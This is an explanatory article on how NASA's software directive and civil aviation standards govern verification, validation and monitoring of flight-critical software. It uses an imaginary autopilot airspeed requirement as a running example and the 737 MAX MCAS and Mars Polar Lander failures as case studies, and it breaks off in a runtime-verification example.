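# Verifying, investigating and monitoring flight-critical software under NASA-style requirements

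## What flight-critical software is and who sets its rules

Flight-critical software is software whose failure can cause the loss of an aircraft or spacecraft, its crew or its passengers. It steers, navigates, controls engines and keeps cabins habitable. No gauge can measure a fault in a program the way a mechanic can measure a crack in a wing spar, so the organisations that build and fly these vehicles rely on written evidence of what the software must do and how engineers checked that it does so. NASA sets the rules for that evidence on its own vehicles. Regulators set them for civil aircraft, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and both rely heavily on standards written by industry committees.

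One example of flight-critical software is the program that controls an airliner's elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, no cable or rod joins the pilot's stick to the tail, so sensors measure how far the pilot has pulled the stick, along with the airspeed, the pitch rate and the current angle of the elevators. Many times a second, the software uses these measurements to compute the correct elevator angle, keeps it within the limits for that speed, and sends a command to a hydraulic actuator. A wrong angle may pass unnoticed if it lasts a few hundredths of a second, but it can destroy the aircraft if it lasts several seconds near the ground. The software that runs the seat-back films is not flight-critical, even though it may be a far larger program.

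### Why software fails differently from hardware

An airliner carries several flight-control computers so that it can survive the loss of one. Against most hardware faults this works very well. Parts wear out, solder joints crack, and now and then a single energetic particle changes a bit in a memory chip, an event that engineers call a single event upset. Faults like these usually strike one box at a time. Suppose that each of three computers breaks down in a given hour with probability *p* = 1/10,000, and that the breakdowns are independent. The chance of losing all three in the same hour is

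$$p^3 = 10^{-12},$$

a thousand times smaller than the one-in-a-billion figure that civil regulators attach to catastrophic failures.

That calculation depends on the computers failing independently, which they don't when the cause is a design fault. A design fault is a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and every copy of the software contains it. If all three computers run the same program on the same inputs, whatever triggers the mistake in one triggers it in the others. If the triggering inputs occur with probability *p* in an hour, the chance of losing all three in that hour is also *p*.

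Such a fault can stay hidden for months. For example, a program might count hundredths of a second since power-on and store the count in a signed 32-bit integer. The counter reaches its maximum of 2,147,483,647 after about 248 days. On the next tick it jumps to a large negative value, and every calculation that uses elapsed time goes wrong. If three computers running this program are switched on together, they all fail at the same time. A test campaign shorter than eight months will miss the fault unless the testers start the counter near its limit. Restarting the computers delays the failure for another 248 days but doesn't fix the fault.

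NASA (2022) distinguishes faults from failures in its software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2D. A fault is the manifestation of an error in software, and it may cause a failure. A failure is the behavior of the software or component when it encounters a fault, with an incorrect or undesired effect. A fault can therefore remain in a fleet's software for the fleet's whole service life without causing a failure, if the conditions that trigger it never occur.

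Random faults and built-in design mistakes call for different evidence. Hardware can have either kind, since a mistake in a chip's design appears in every copy, as it does with software. For random faults, engineers can estimate how often a part breaks and calculate a probability of failure per flight hour. For built-in mistakes, regulators ask for development assurance, meaning evidence that the developers worked in a disciplined way and checked each step. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on system safety for large airplanes, covers both.

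### Verification and validation

Suppose the elevator computer's software must never move the elevators faster than 20 degrees per second, a limit meant to protect the actuators. Engineers feed thousands of gentle and violent stick movements into a test rig, and the elevators never exceed the limit. The software has passed verification, the check that software meets its written requirements.

On a gusty approach, the pilot has to move the stick fast, and the elevators lag behind it. The pilot pulls harder to compensate, the nose overshoots, and the correction overshoots the other way, until the aircraft is pitching up and down close to the runway. The program meets its requirement, but the limit was too low for the job. The software therefore fails validation, which checks that the requirements, and the software built to them, do what is needed in actual use. Further tests against the same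 requirement would not have revealed the problem, because the software would have passed them.

In an appendix to NPR 7150.2D, NASA says that verification ensures "you built it right" and validation ensures "you built the right thing". The appendix also reproduces several definitions of validation from outside standards, but one of them, an evaluation of whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", describes verification. In civil aviation, the word "validation" tends to apply to the requirements themselves. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, refers to validating requirements and verifying the implementation. In that sense, engineers can and should begin validation before anyone has written code.

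### NASA's rules

NPR 7150.2D is NASA's agency-wide directive on software engineering. Its requirements are numbered sentences containing the word "shall", and most of them fall on the project manager. The directive applies to NASA headquarters and centres, and to contractors and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory only to the extent specified in their contracts or agreements. Tashakkor (2024), in *Verification and Validation of the OS for NASA*, notes that centres, programs and projects can add requirements. Projects can also ask for relief from requirements, which NASA calls tailoring, if they record the risk and get the signature of the designated technical authority.

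Two documents accompany the directive. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), numbered NASA-STD-8739.8B, sets out what assurance and safety staff must check against each requirement. It also governs independent verification and validation, which is checking by an organisation separate from the developer. The software handbook, NASA-HDBK-2203, is non-binding guidance that gives the reasons behind each requirement, advice on meeting it and lessons from past projects.

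How much of the directive applies depends on the software's class.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space systems | Launch abort selection, life support, control of aerodynamic surfaces during entry |
| B | Space systems without a crew; large-scale NASA aircraft | A probe's navigation, the autopilot of a large experimental aircraft |
| C | Mission support; smaller NASA aircraft; major research facilities | The autopilot of a smaller aircraft, CubeSat software, wind-tunnel control |
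| D | Basic science, engineering design and research tools | Computer-aided design, experimental displays in a flight simulator |
| E | Exploration of design concepts, minor analyses | Rough performance models, file converters |
| F | Business and general computing | Payroll, the NASA web portal |

If two classes seem to fit, the project uses the higher one, and the NASA Chief Engineer settles disputes. The boundaries are not entirely clear, because Class D excludes software that operates an airborne vehicle, but its examples include flight software for tethered or caged drones.

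NASA lists autopilots under both Class B and Class C, depending on whether the aircraft is "large-scale", which means a life-cycle cost above $250 million. A faulty autopilot can kill the crew of a cheaper aircraft too, but NASA also bases the class on how the software is used, its importance to major programs, how much people depend on the system, its complexity and the size of the agency's investment.

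A separate designation, safety-critical, deals with danger directly. Software gets it by meeting any one of five criteria in the standard:

- it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition;
- it controls or mitigates one;
- it controls safety-critical functions;
- it limits the damage once a hazardous event has occurred;
- it detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action.

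A finding that software is safety-critical must trace back to a hazard analysis. An elevator computer on a NASA aircraft would clearly meet the first and third criteria, whatever the aircraft cost, and the designation would bring extra design and testing obligations. "Safety-critical" is broader than "flight-critical" because NASA's definition also covers severe injury, major damage and mission failure. The designation is tied to software class only in that Class E software cannot be safety-critical, so a project that finds a hazard in such software must move it up to Class D or higher.

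The directive took effect on 8 March 2022 and expires on 8 March 2027. It does not apply retroactively to work that began before it took effect. NASA gives the existing systems of the International Space Station, Hubble and Chandra as examples, although the responsible mission directorate decides how the directive applies to the current and future phases of older programs. NASA is planning a successor, and referred to a "forward plan for NPR 7150.2E" in a May 2026 article about the handbook. It did not appear to have issued that version by mid-November 2026, when the handbook's home page still listed 7150.2D as current and had no entry for 7150.2E. NASA made the three earlier version changes on or before the old version's expiry date, and it has revalidated some other directives instead of replacing them, so the March 2027 expiry need not leave a gap.

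### Civil aviation's rules

A different chain of documents governs an airliner's software. For transport airplanes in the United States, the top document is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation rules, which has the force of law and covers equipment and systems in general. The FAA revised its system safety rules in August 2024, partly to reduce the risk from new technology in flight control systems. NIST's *FAA Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B* (2024) reproduces this aim from the rule.

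Industry documents describe how to satisfy the regulation. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A covers safety assessment, and DO-178C covers software. RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same guidance as ED-12C.

The documents apply to the elevator computer in sequence. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as controlling pitch, and work out what would happen if each one were lost or malfunctioned. They rank each outcome as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without safety effect. The ranking sets the software level, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. Elevators swinging fully down without a command would be catastrophic, so the software that could cause it is Level A. Developers must then meet every DO-178C objective for that level and keep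 records that prove they did.

NASA's software classes and DO-178C's levels use letters differently. NASA's Class A covers systems that carry people in space or directly support them there. DO-178C's Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, whatever the aircraft. The autopilot of a large NASA research aircraft is Class B, but the same function on an airliner could need Level A.

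DO-178C is also voluntary in a limited sense. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way of showing compliance for type-certificated aircraft, engines and propellers, and for equipment that the FAA authorises separately. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses this one, it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's counterpart, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and to have the agency's approval. The technical content of the FAA and EASA documents matches as far as practicable.

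Much of the software now flying was approved under older versions of DO-178. Under certain conditions, the FAA lets companies with sound DO-178B processes keep using them for new software. For software approved under versions before DO-178B, it has a table that converts the old levels to current ones. For example, software that met Level 2 of DO-178A can be used where the aircraft needs Level B, C or D, but not where it needs Level A. The rules a program had to meet therefore depend on when the authority approved it.

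Official recognition of the system-level guidance lags behind its publication. SAE International issued ARP4754B in December 2023, mainly for large airplanes, though it may also suit smaller airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers. The FAA formally recognises this line of guidance through its circular *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), which is still active and names the previous edition, ARP4754A. According to *ARP4754B Explained*, a page by Jama Software, which sells requirements-management tools, no revision of the circular cites the new edition, but EASA issued guidance based on it in December 2024.

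### Three kinds of self-monitoring

Both sets of rules deal mostly with work that engineers finish before a flight. Software or hardware aboard can also check the system's behaviour while it operates, and any such checking is called self-monitoring. Built-in checks are tests that developers write into the flight computer, such as a comparison of two sensors that ought to agree. Monitors generated from requirements are separate components that a tool produces from a precisely written requirement, and they report when the vehicle violates it. Monitors with authority to act can also override the main controller or hand control to a simpler one that engineers trust more.

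That last arrangement meets NASA's fifth criterion because the monitor detects a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action. The monitor is therefore safety-critical software too. It can contain its own design faults, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the software it checks.

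## How NASA's requirements turn into evidence

Consider the autopilot of a large research aircraft that NASA is building, which makes it Class B software. One of its requirements reads:

> While flying, if the airspeed drops below 100 m/s, the autopilot shall increase the airspeed above 100 m/s in less than 10 seconds.

The aircraft is imaginary, but NPR 7150.2D sets out the actual steps a project must take with such a sentence. It numbers each step with the prefix SWE, for software engineering, and most steps produce a record. By the time NASA accepts the autopilot, engineers should be able to trace this sentence back to a hazard and forward to a test result.

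### From a hazard to a written requirement

An aircraft stalls when it flies below the minimum airspeed its wings need to hold it up. The airflow separates from the wings and lift drops sharply. Safety engineers record the stall as a hazard and list what could cause it and what could prevent it. The autopilot goes on both lists because it could reduce thrust at the wrong moment or add thrust in time.

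The project manager is responsible for this hazard analysis and its independent review. Under SWE-205, the manager and the safety and mission assurance organisation then decide whether each software component is safety-critical. According to NASA's handbook page *SWE-205*, assurance staff confirm that the hazard reports include every known way the software could contribute to a hazard, including by failing to act. An engineering official and a safety official must agree on the label, and under NASA's *SWE-023* any disagreement goes up both of their chains of command. The autopilot plainly qualifies as safety-critical. The step produces a hazard report and a recorded decision, which the project can revisit as the design matures.

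Safety analysts also divide the software's functions into those that must work, such as raising the airspeed in flight, and those that must not, such as opening the throttles while mechanics stand beside a parked aircraft. Preventing the latter is one reason for the words "while flying". They also check that no single sensor can trigger a critical action, so one blocked airspeed probe should not be enough to make the autopilot push the nose down.

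Under SWE-050, the project manager must have the software requirements recorded, approved and maintained. NASA expects each one to be clear, consistent with the others, traceable to a higher-level requirement and possible to verify individually. Under SWE-051, engineers also analyze them by comparing them with the system requirements, the safety and reliability analyses and the hardware specifications.

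For the airspeed requirement, some of that analysis is simple mechanics. Suppose a gust cuts the airspeed to 95 m/s and the engines need five seconds to respond. The aircraft then has five seconds to gain 5 m/s, an acceleration of 1 m/s². If it weighs 100 tonnes, that takes 100 kilonewtons of thrust beyond what it needs to hold a steady speed. If the engines can't supply this, the autopilot has to lower the nose and trade height for speed. With thrust and drag in balance, the height lost is

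$$\Delta h = \frac{100^2 - 95^2}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 50 \text{ metres}.$$

Fifty metres hardly matters at cruising altitude, but it could be fatal just before landing. To record this kind of finding, SWE-184 requires the project manager to include in the requirements document the safety constraints, controls, mitigations and assumptions that connect the hardware, the operator and the software. Here they would include the engines' response time and the lowest height at which the autopilot may lower the nose. The result is an approved software requirements specification, and SWE-053 requires the manager to track every later change to it.

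### Tracing the requirement in both directions

Traceability means recorded links that engineers can follow from a hazard to a test and back. SWE-052 makes the project manager responsible for these links, and the software's class determines which ones the project needs. Class E software has no tracing requirement.

| Software requirements linked to | Classes A, B and C | Class D | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|
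| Higher-level requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| System hazards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design components, and from those to code | Yes | No | No |
| Verifications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-conformances (recorded defects) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the airspeed requirement, the entries might look like this:

| Element | Identifier | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | HAZ-07 | Stall at low airspeed |
| Higher-level requirement | SYS-112 | The aircraft shall stay above its minimum safe speed under autopilot control |
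| Software requirement | AP-031 | The airspeed requirement |
| Design component | D-14 | Speed protection |
| Code | speed_protect | The routine that commands thrust and pitch |
| Verification | T-208 to T-215 | Eight simulated losses of airspeed |
| Non-conformance | NC-452 | Recovery took 11.3 seconds with one engine out |

Reading the table forward exposes missing work, such as a requirement with no test, and reading it backward exposes extra work. Suppose an engineer finds that the speed-protection routine ignores airspeed for three seconds after the flaps move, and no requirement calls for this. NASA's *SWE-052* calls such an element an "orphan". The project team and the assurance staff must discuss whether the aircraft needs it, and if it does, they add the missing requirement. If new wind-tunnel data raised the limit from 100 to 105 m/s, the table would also show which code to revise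 and which eight tests to repeat.

NASA added the links to hazards and non-conformances in revision C of the directive, in 2019. Revision D replaced "test procedures" with "verification(s)", which also covers analysis and inspection. The table still has a gap at Class D, which can include safety-critical software. It requires links from Class D requirements to hazards and verifications, but not to design or code. SWE-184 doesn't apply to Class D by default either. A reviewer could therefore confirm that somebody had tested a hazard-related requirement but have no recorded way to find the code that implements it.

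Even a full table doesn't show whether the tests are any good, because a link records only that somebody connected two items. A test that gradually lowers the airspeed to 99 m/s in calm air, with every engine running, would fill the verification entry just as well as a test with a violent gust. Someone who understands the aircraft has to read the test to judge whether it is adequate.

### Validation, testing and acceptance

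SWE-055 requires the project manager to validate the requirements so that the software will perform as intended in its real environment. NASA suggests rapid prototypes and reviews with the customer. For the autopilot, pilots might fly a prototype in a simulator and report that ten seconds is tolerable at altitude but far too long on approach. Engineers would then revise the specification to reflect those findings. They can also translate the requirement into formal logic, which exposes ambiguities that a simulator session may miss.

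SWE-066 requires projects to test software against its requirements. SWE-192 is stricter for any requirement that traces to a hazardous event, its cause or its mitigation, which the project must verify "through test". For AP-031, a calculation showing that the autopilot should recover in time would not be enough.

The testers start from the approved requirement, a written test plan and procedures (SWE-065), and a version of the software under configuration control (SWE-187), so that everyone knows which version they tested. For Classes A to C, NASA recommends but does not require that an organisation outside the development team plan, conduct, witness and approve the formal tests. Safety analysts also review the plans. In NASA's sequence, hazard analysis runs through three phases of safety review, and between the second and third the analysts check that the tests include enough abnormal situations.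 For the autopilot, these might be a sudden gust, a failed engine or a faulty airspeed probe. The testers then write a report, and the project must evaluate the results and record the evaluation (SWE-068). Because the code is safety-critical, it must also meet limits on complexity and a strict measure of test coverage, MC/DC.

Suppose seven of the eight tests pass and the eighth fails because the aircraft takes 11.3 seconds to recover with one engine out. The testers record a non-conformance and grade its severity on a scale whose top level covers loss of life or of the vehicle. Because the defect traces through AP-031 to the stall hazard, the safety engineers cannot close that part of the hazard report. The developers correct the code, and the testers repeat the failed test along with older ones to check that the correction hasn't broken anything else (SWE-191).

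The project manager defines the acceptance criteria in advance (SWE-034). SWE-194 requires the manager to verify before delivery that all the requirements for that delivery "have been met or dispositioned", that the software includes the approved changes, and that the developers have resolved every defect marked for resolution. "Dispositioned" means that someone with authority has made a formal decision about the item, which the acceptance file records along with the passed tests. NASA could therefore accept the autopilot despite the 11.3-second result if the responsible people judged the risk tolerable, perhaps with a restriction on where the aircraft may fly.

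### Independent verification and validation

A project team under pressure to deliver has reasons to interpret an 11.3-second result favourably. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) assigns some of the checking to an organisation that is separate from the developer in technical judgement, management and funding. NASA's own IV&V Facility does this checking, and NASA funds and manages the work independently of the project.

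SWE-141 requires IV&V for three groups of projects:

- Category 1 projects, the top tier in NASA's rules for space flight projects;
- Category 2 projects whose payloads are in risk class A or B, a scale unrelated to the software classes;
- any other project that a senior official selects.

The directive is inconsistent about who that official is. In its main text, the head of the responsible mission directorate makes the selection, but in the table at the back, the NASA Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance does. The table agrees with NASA's 2026 account of the handbook. The difference could matter in a dispute, because the first official runs the missions and the second oversees their safety.

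The first two groups depend on rules for space flight projects and payloads, so a research aircraft would probably get IV&V only if it were selected. Its autopilot software may therefore never go through IV&V, even if it can stall the aircraft with people aboard.

If the project is selected for IV&V, SWE-131 requires a plan, drawn up with the IV&V organisation. A board reviews the scope of NASA's IV&V work each year as part of budget planning. The analysts assess risk and concentrate on the behaviours that matter most, rather than checking everything. SWE-178 entitles them to the development documents, source code and data they need. NASA adds that the project should supply these electronically in their original format, not as PDFs, and should give the analysts read-only access to its repositories where possible. With the original files, analysts can run their own tools on the speed-protection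 code instead of relying on the developers' description of it.

Under SWE-179, the project manager must respond to each issue and risk the IV&V analysts submit and track it to closure. The wording doesn't require the manager to agree. If the analysts object that nobody has tested a loss of airspeed during a turn, the manager may order the test or explain why it is unnecessary. IV&V thus guarantees that the objection gets a recorded answer, but its quality depends on the manager and the officials who review it.

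NASA's *02.00. Software Assurance and Software Safety Activity Overview* argues that IV&V makes the early discovery of high-risk errors more likely, and that its staff, having worked on many projects, may recognise risks that a manager does not. Both are plausible reasons to expect a benefit, but they aren't measurements of one. Measuring the benefit would require counting the serious defects that IV&V found after the developer's own checks had missed them, ideally with a comparison to similar projects that had no IV&V.

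### How a project gets relief

Tashakkor counts 101 project-level requirements in the directive that apply to Classes A and B, 93 to Class C, 65 to Class D and 12 to Class E. A table called the requirements mapping matrix lists them all, with an X for each class a requirement applies to. Each project fills in its own copy, marking which requirements it will meet, which are irrelevant and which it wants relief from.

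Suppose the autopilot team has no rig that can reproduce an engine failure realistically and wants to replace that one test with a calculation. The team must request relief from SWE-192, giving its reasons, evaluating the risk and pointing to the supporting material. The matrix lists the authority for each requirement. For SWE-192 this is the NASA centre running the project, so the centre's engineering and safety authorities would have to sign. The responsible manager must formally accept the risk. Because human safety is at stake, NASA also requires formal agreement from the people who would take the risk, in this case the flight crew, or from their official spokesperson.

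Other requests go to a higher authority. For example, only the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance can make the final decision on relief from IV&V. The authorities must also check that the project has classified its software correctly and that the requirements it calls irrelevant really are irrelevant. The project archives a signed matrix, which serves as both the request and the approval.

Projects can seek relief from any requirement in the matrix. Two compliant Class B autopilots may therefore have gone through different tests, so a claim of compliance with NPR 7150.2D is hard to interpret without the project's signed matrix. NASA verifies compliance through the submitted matrices and through surveys, audits and reviews. Its assurance standard requires assurance staff to audit each project's development processes at least once every two years.

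### Generated code and code written by AI

Engineers often design control software as a diagram of connected blocks, and a tool turns the diagram into source code. SWE-146 governs this practice for Classes A, B, C and F. The project must validate the tool, limit where the generated code will be used, compare actual use with planned use, and control the versions of the tool, its input and its output. It also needs a policy for manual changes to the output.

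The most demanding item concerns the code itself. Since revision C, NASA has required projects to verify and validate generated code "using the same software standards and processes as hand-generated code". The earlier wording called for verification and validation without naming a standard. Generated code gets equal treatment because the generator can contain design faults, the diagram can be wrong, and the resulting errors can stall an aircraft just as a programmer's mistake can. NASA applies a similar rule to reused and off-the-shelf components in SWE-211, and Tashakkor cites the European rocket Ariane 5 as a case where developers did not test reused software to that level.

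SWE-146 doesn't mention artificial intelligence. NASA's *8.25*, the handbook's topic on AI, deals mainly with AI that runs inside a system. NASA recommends keeping such AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. Using an AI model on the ground to write autopilot code is different, because the finished code is ordinary software that engineers can read and test. Still, NASA links the topic to SWE-146, and the directive's definition of software includes auto-generated code. This suggests that speed-protection code from an AI model needs the same traces, tests and coverage as code from a programmer.

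Some parts of SWE-146 are poorly suited to AI. A conventional code generator normally produces the same code from the same diagram, so engineers can validate it on sample inputs and expect it to keep behaving the same way. A language model may return different code for the same prompt, and its supplier may replace the model from one month to the next. Validating the tool then gives less assurance, and engineers have to rely more on checking each piece of output. AI may make writing code much faster without reducing the time needed to gather evidence for it.

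If AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests may not be independent of the code. For example, a model might treat an airspeed reading in knots as metres per second in both the speed-protection code and its tests. The tests would pass, but the autopilot would accept about half the airspeed it should. NASA already recommends that someone other than the developer design the coverage tests for safety-critical code, so that mistaken assumptions are caught, and the same reasoning applies to AI. In its 2026 article on the handbook, NASA calls for qualified staff to review and approve AI-generated plans, checklists and evidence mappings, and for projects to record versions and reviewers. Where AI affects the derivation of requirements or the analysis of test data, projects should plan for reproducibility and independent assessment.

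### How DO-178C's objectives compare

The civil standard sets objectives, such as showing that the code complies with the low-level requirements. It has 71 for Level A software, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. The developer writes a plan for meeting them, which the certification authority reviews. NASA's list is longer partly because it also covers management, including cost estimates and staff training.

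NASA and civil practice both require tracing, but civil practice divides the last part of the chain more finely. *P10.STM Sample* (2023), a sample airworthiness checklist whose clause numbers match DO-178C's, has separate entries for linking requirements to test cases, test cases to test procedures, and procedures to results, while NASA's table covers all three in one line.

The two approaches differ more on independence. At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require it, but the standard only asks that someone other than an item's developer verify it, and both people may work for the same company. NASA's IV&V, where it applies, is far more separate. But an airliner's developer must convince an outside regulator, while the officials who grant relief from requirements on a NASA project belong to the same agency as the project.

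The two also differ on generated code. Under DO-178C, a developer who qualifies a code generator to a high enough standard can skip some of the checks on its output. SWE-146 has no such provision, so a NASA project that wanted to skip those checks would have to request relief.

### Process evidence and product evidence

In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council argued that a rigorous process helps to preserve evidence of dependability but is not itself such evidence. The committee said developers should state explicitly which properties the system must have and what they assume about its surroundings, and then show that the system has those properties under those assumptions.

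Parts of NASA's guidance are open to this criticism. The SWE-023 page defines "objective evidence" as a documented fact showing that assurance or safety staff confirmed or performed an activity. Its examples include meeting minutes with attendance lists, signatures on reviewed products, a dated email saying that someone has confirmed something, and the percentage of software-related hazards that trace to requirements. All of these could be the same whether the autopilot recovers the airspeed in eight seconds or never recovers it.

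The 11.3-second result in the test reports came from running the software, and SWE-192 requires projects to obtain results like it for every hazard-related requirement. A pass is worth little unless the project has records to show that the version on the test rig is the version in the aircraft and that the testers were working from the current requirement. The committee accepted this point. The criticism is right about an attendance list presented as proof of safety, but configuration records and traces are a necessary part of the evidence.

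NPR 7150.2D has no numbered requirement for a safety case, a document that argues from the evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NASA does recommend one for AI, covering hazards, mitigations, operating conditions and the remaining risk, so its advice on AI is closer to the committee's position than its rules for ordinary flight software are. For the autopilot, a safety case would have to explain why eight simulated losses of airspeed are enough to represent the gusts, weights and failures that the aircraft will meet. The nearest equivalent in NASA's chain is the safety analysts' review of the test plans, and its value depends on whether the analysts ask why eight are enough.

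## When the requirement itself is wrong or ambiguous

Software that passes verification can still fail validation when a written requirement is wrong or missing. Such errors contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and probably destroyed a NASA Mars lander.

### MCAS and the four-second pilot

Boeing mounted the 737 MAX's new, larger engines further forward and higher than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle grows too large. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires for certification, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance slacken, although the rules require a smooth transition. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack grew too large, MCAS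 tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces how the design of MCAS changed. At first MCAS could act only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching sides from flight to flight. Boeing had built an earlier MCAS with more safeguards for an Air Force tanker. That version took data from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the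 stick.

Boeing accepted a single sensor on the MAX partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise a mistaken MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency, and respond within about four seconds. Under that assumption, the hazard rating was too low to require a second sensor. Boeing had contrary evidence as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the finding, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

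On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a falsely high angle of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS activated four times, killing 157. The sensor fault had also set off several warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) states that Boeing had never evaluated how those warnings together would affect pilots' responses.

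In both accidents, MCAS violated Boeing's own requirements that it have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and not interfere with recovery from a dive. These requirements were broad statements about the aircraft, but the software followed a narrower rule about a sensor reading, which could seem to satisfy them when the sensor worked. Engineers reviewed a test flight in June 2016 in which MCAS had counteracted the pilot's trim inputs, and recorded "No real requirement violation" in their minutes. They also discussed what would happen if a sensor falsely read high, and saw no need for a redesign. After the first crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no "noncompliances".

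### The sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's software

NASA's Mars Polar Lander began its descent on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission. Its review board's March 2000 report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, concludes that the software probably shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the ground.

Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor falsely indicate touchdown, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds.

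The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and set a flag when two readings in a row showed contact. Any pulse of 20 milliseconds or more would set the flag. For a shorter pulse lasting *d* milliseconds, with *d* between 10 and 20, the chance was (*d* − 10)/10 if its timing was random, so a 16-millisecond pulse had a 60% chance. Nothing cleared the flag afterwards. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The pulse had ended, so the sensor passed the check, but the flag was still set and the software would have cut the engines. The lander was then falling at about 13 m/s in Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s², so it would have hit the ground at

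$$v = \sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.7 \times 40} \approx 22 \text{ m/s}.$$

To prevent this, the system requirements prohibited the software from using touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40. When they copied the touchdown requirements into the software specification, they left out only the sentence containing this prohibition. The unit tests checked the software against its specification, so none of them covered the prohibition. Another requirement added to the danger by making the software start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload steady. The software was therefore already reading them when the legs unfolded.

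Traceability might not have exposed the missing sentence, because it was the last part of a longer numbered requirement and the rest of that requirement did appear in the software specification. A table with one row per requirement would have looked complete. Even if the sentence had been included, a programmer might have thought that storing a reading didn't count as using it, because the sentence didn't mention brief false signals.

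Engineers had several chances to notice the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the pulses, but reviewers did not consider them at the code review two weeks later, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. In June 1998, the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but technicians had miswired the sensors because of a faulty drawing. The team corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the footpads, but did not unfold the legs again. The fault emerged during a test of the next lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early and released it, and the engines shut down anyway. Adding one line of code to reset the flag fixes the problem.

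The evidence is strong but indirect, because Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent. JPL twice unfolded the legs of the next lander at Mars-like temperatures, and both times at least one pulse was long enough to cause a shutdown. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence compelling but does not rule out other causes.

### How often requirements are at fault

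The best-known counts come from two older spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied the errors engineers found while integrating and testing the spacecraft's software. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning their effects could be significant or catastrophic. The most common sources were differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. Mars Polar Lander fits both descriptions. Because engineers caught the Voyager and Galileo errors in testing, the counts can't show how often such errors cause a loss.

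In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined how requirements for the onboard software of seven spacecraft changed after launch. When a problem in flight led to a change, the old requirement had rarely been incorrect. More often, engineers added a new one to handle a rare event or compensate for faulty hardware. In a 2004 article, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski argued that engineers continue to discover requirements after such systems enter service. This work suggests that checking the requirements already in a specification will miss many problems, but the studies are small and cover old spacecraft, so they don't provide an error rate for current software.

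### Two readings of the airspeed requirement

The airspeed requirement, AP-031, seems clear by comparison. If the airspeed drops below 100 m/s in flight, the autopilot must raise it above 100 m/s in less than 10 seconds. *Runtime Verification with Ogma* (Perez, 2023), a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses this sentence to show how much ordinary English differs from a formula.

Suppose that the aircraft meets a gust and records its airspeed every two seconds:

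| Time after the drop (s) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (m/s) | 103 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 101 | 99 | 97 | 102 | 104 | 105 | 105 |

If the airspeed only has to exceed 100 m/s once before the deadline, the autopilot passes. The airspeed reaches 101 m/s after six seconds, and when it drops below 100 m/s at eight seconds, it recovers within another four. If the airspeed has to stay above 100 m/s for, say, five seconds, the autopilot fails, because the airspeed drops back below 100 m/s two seconds after reaching 101.

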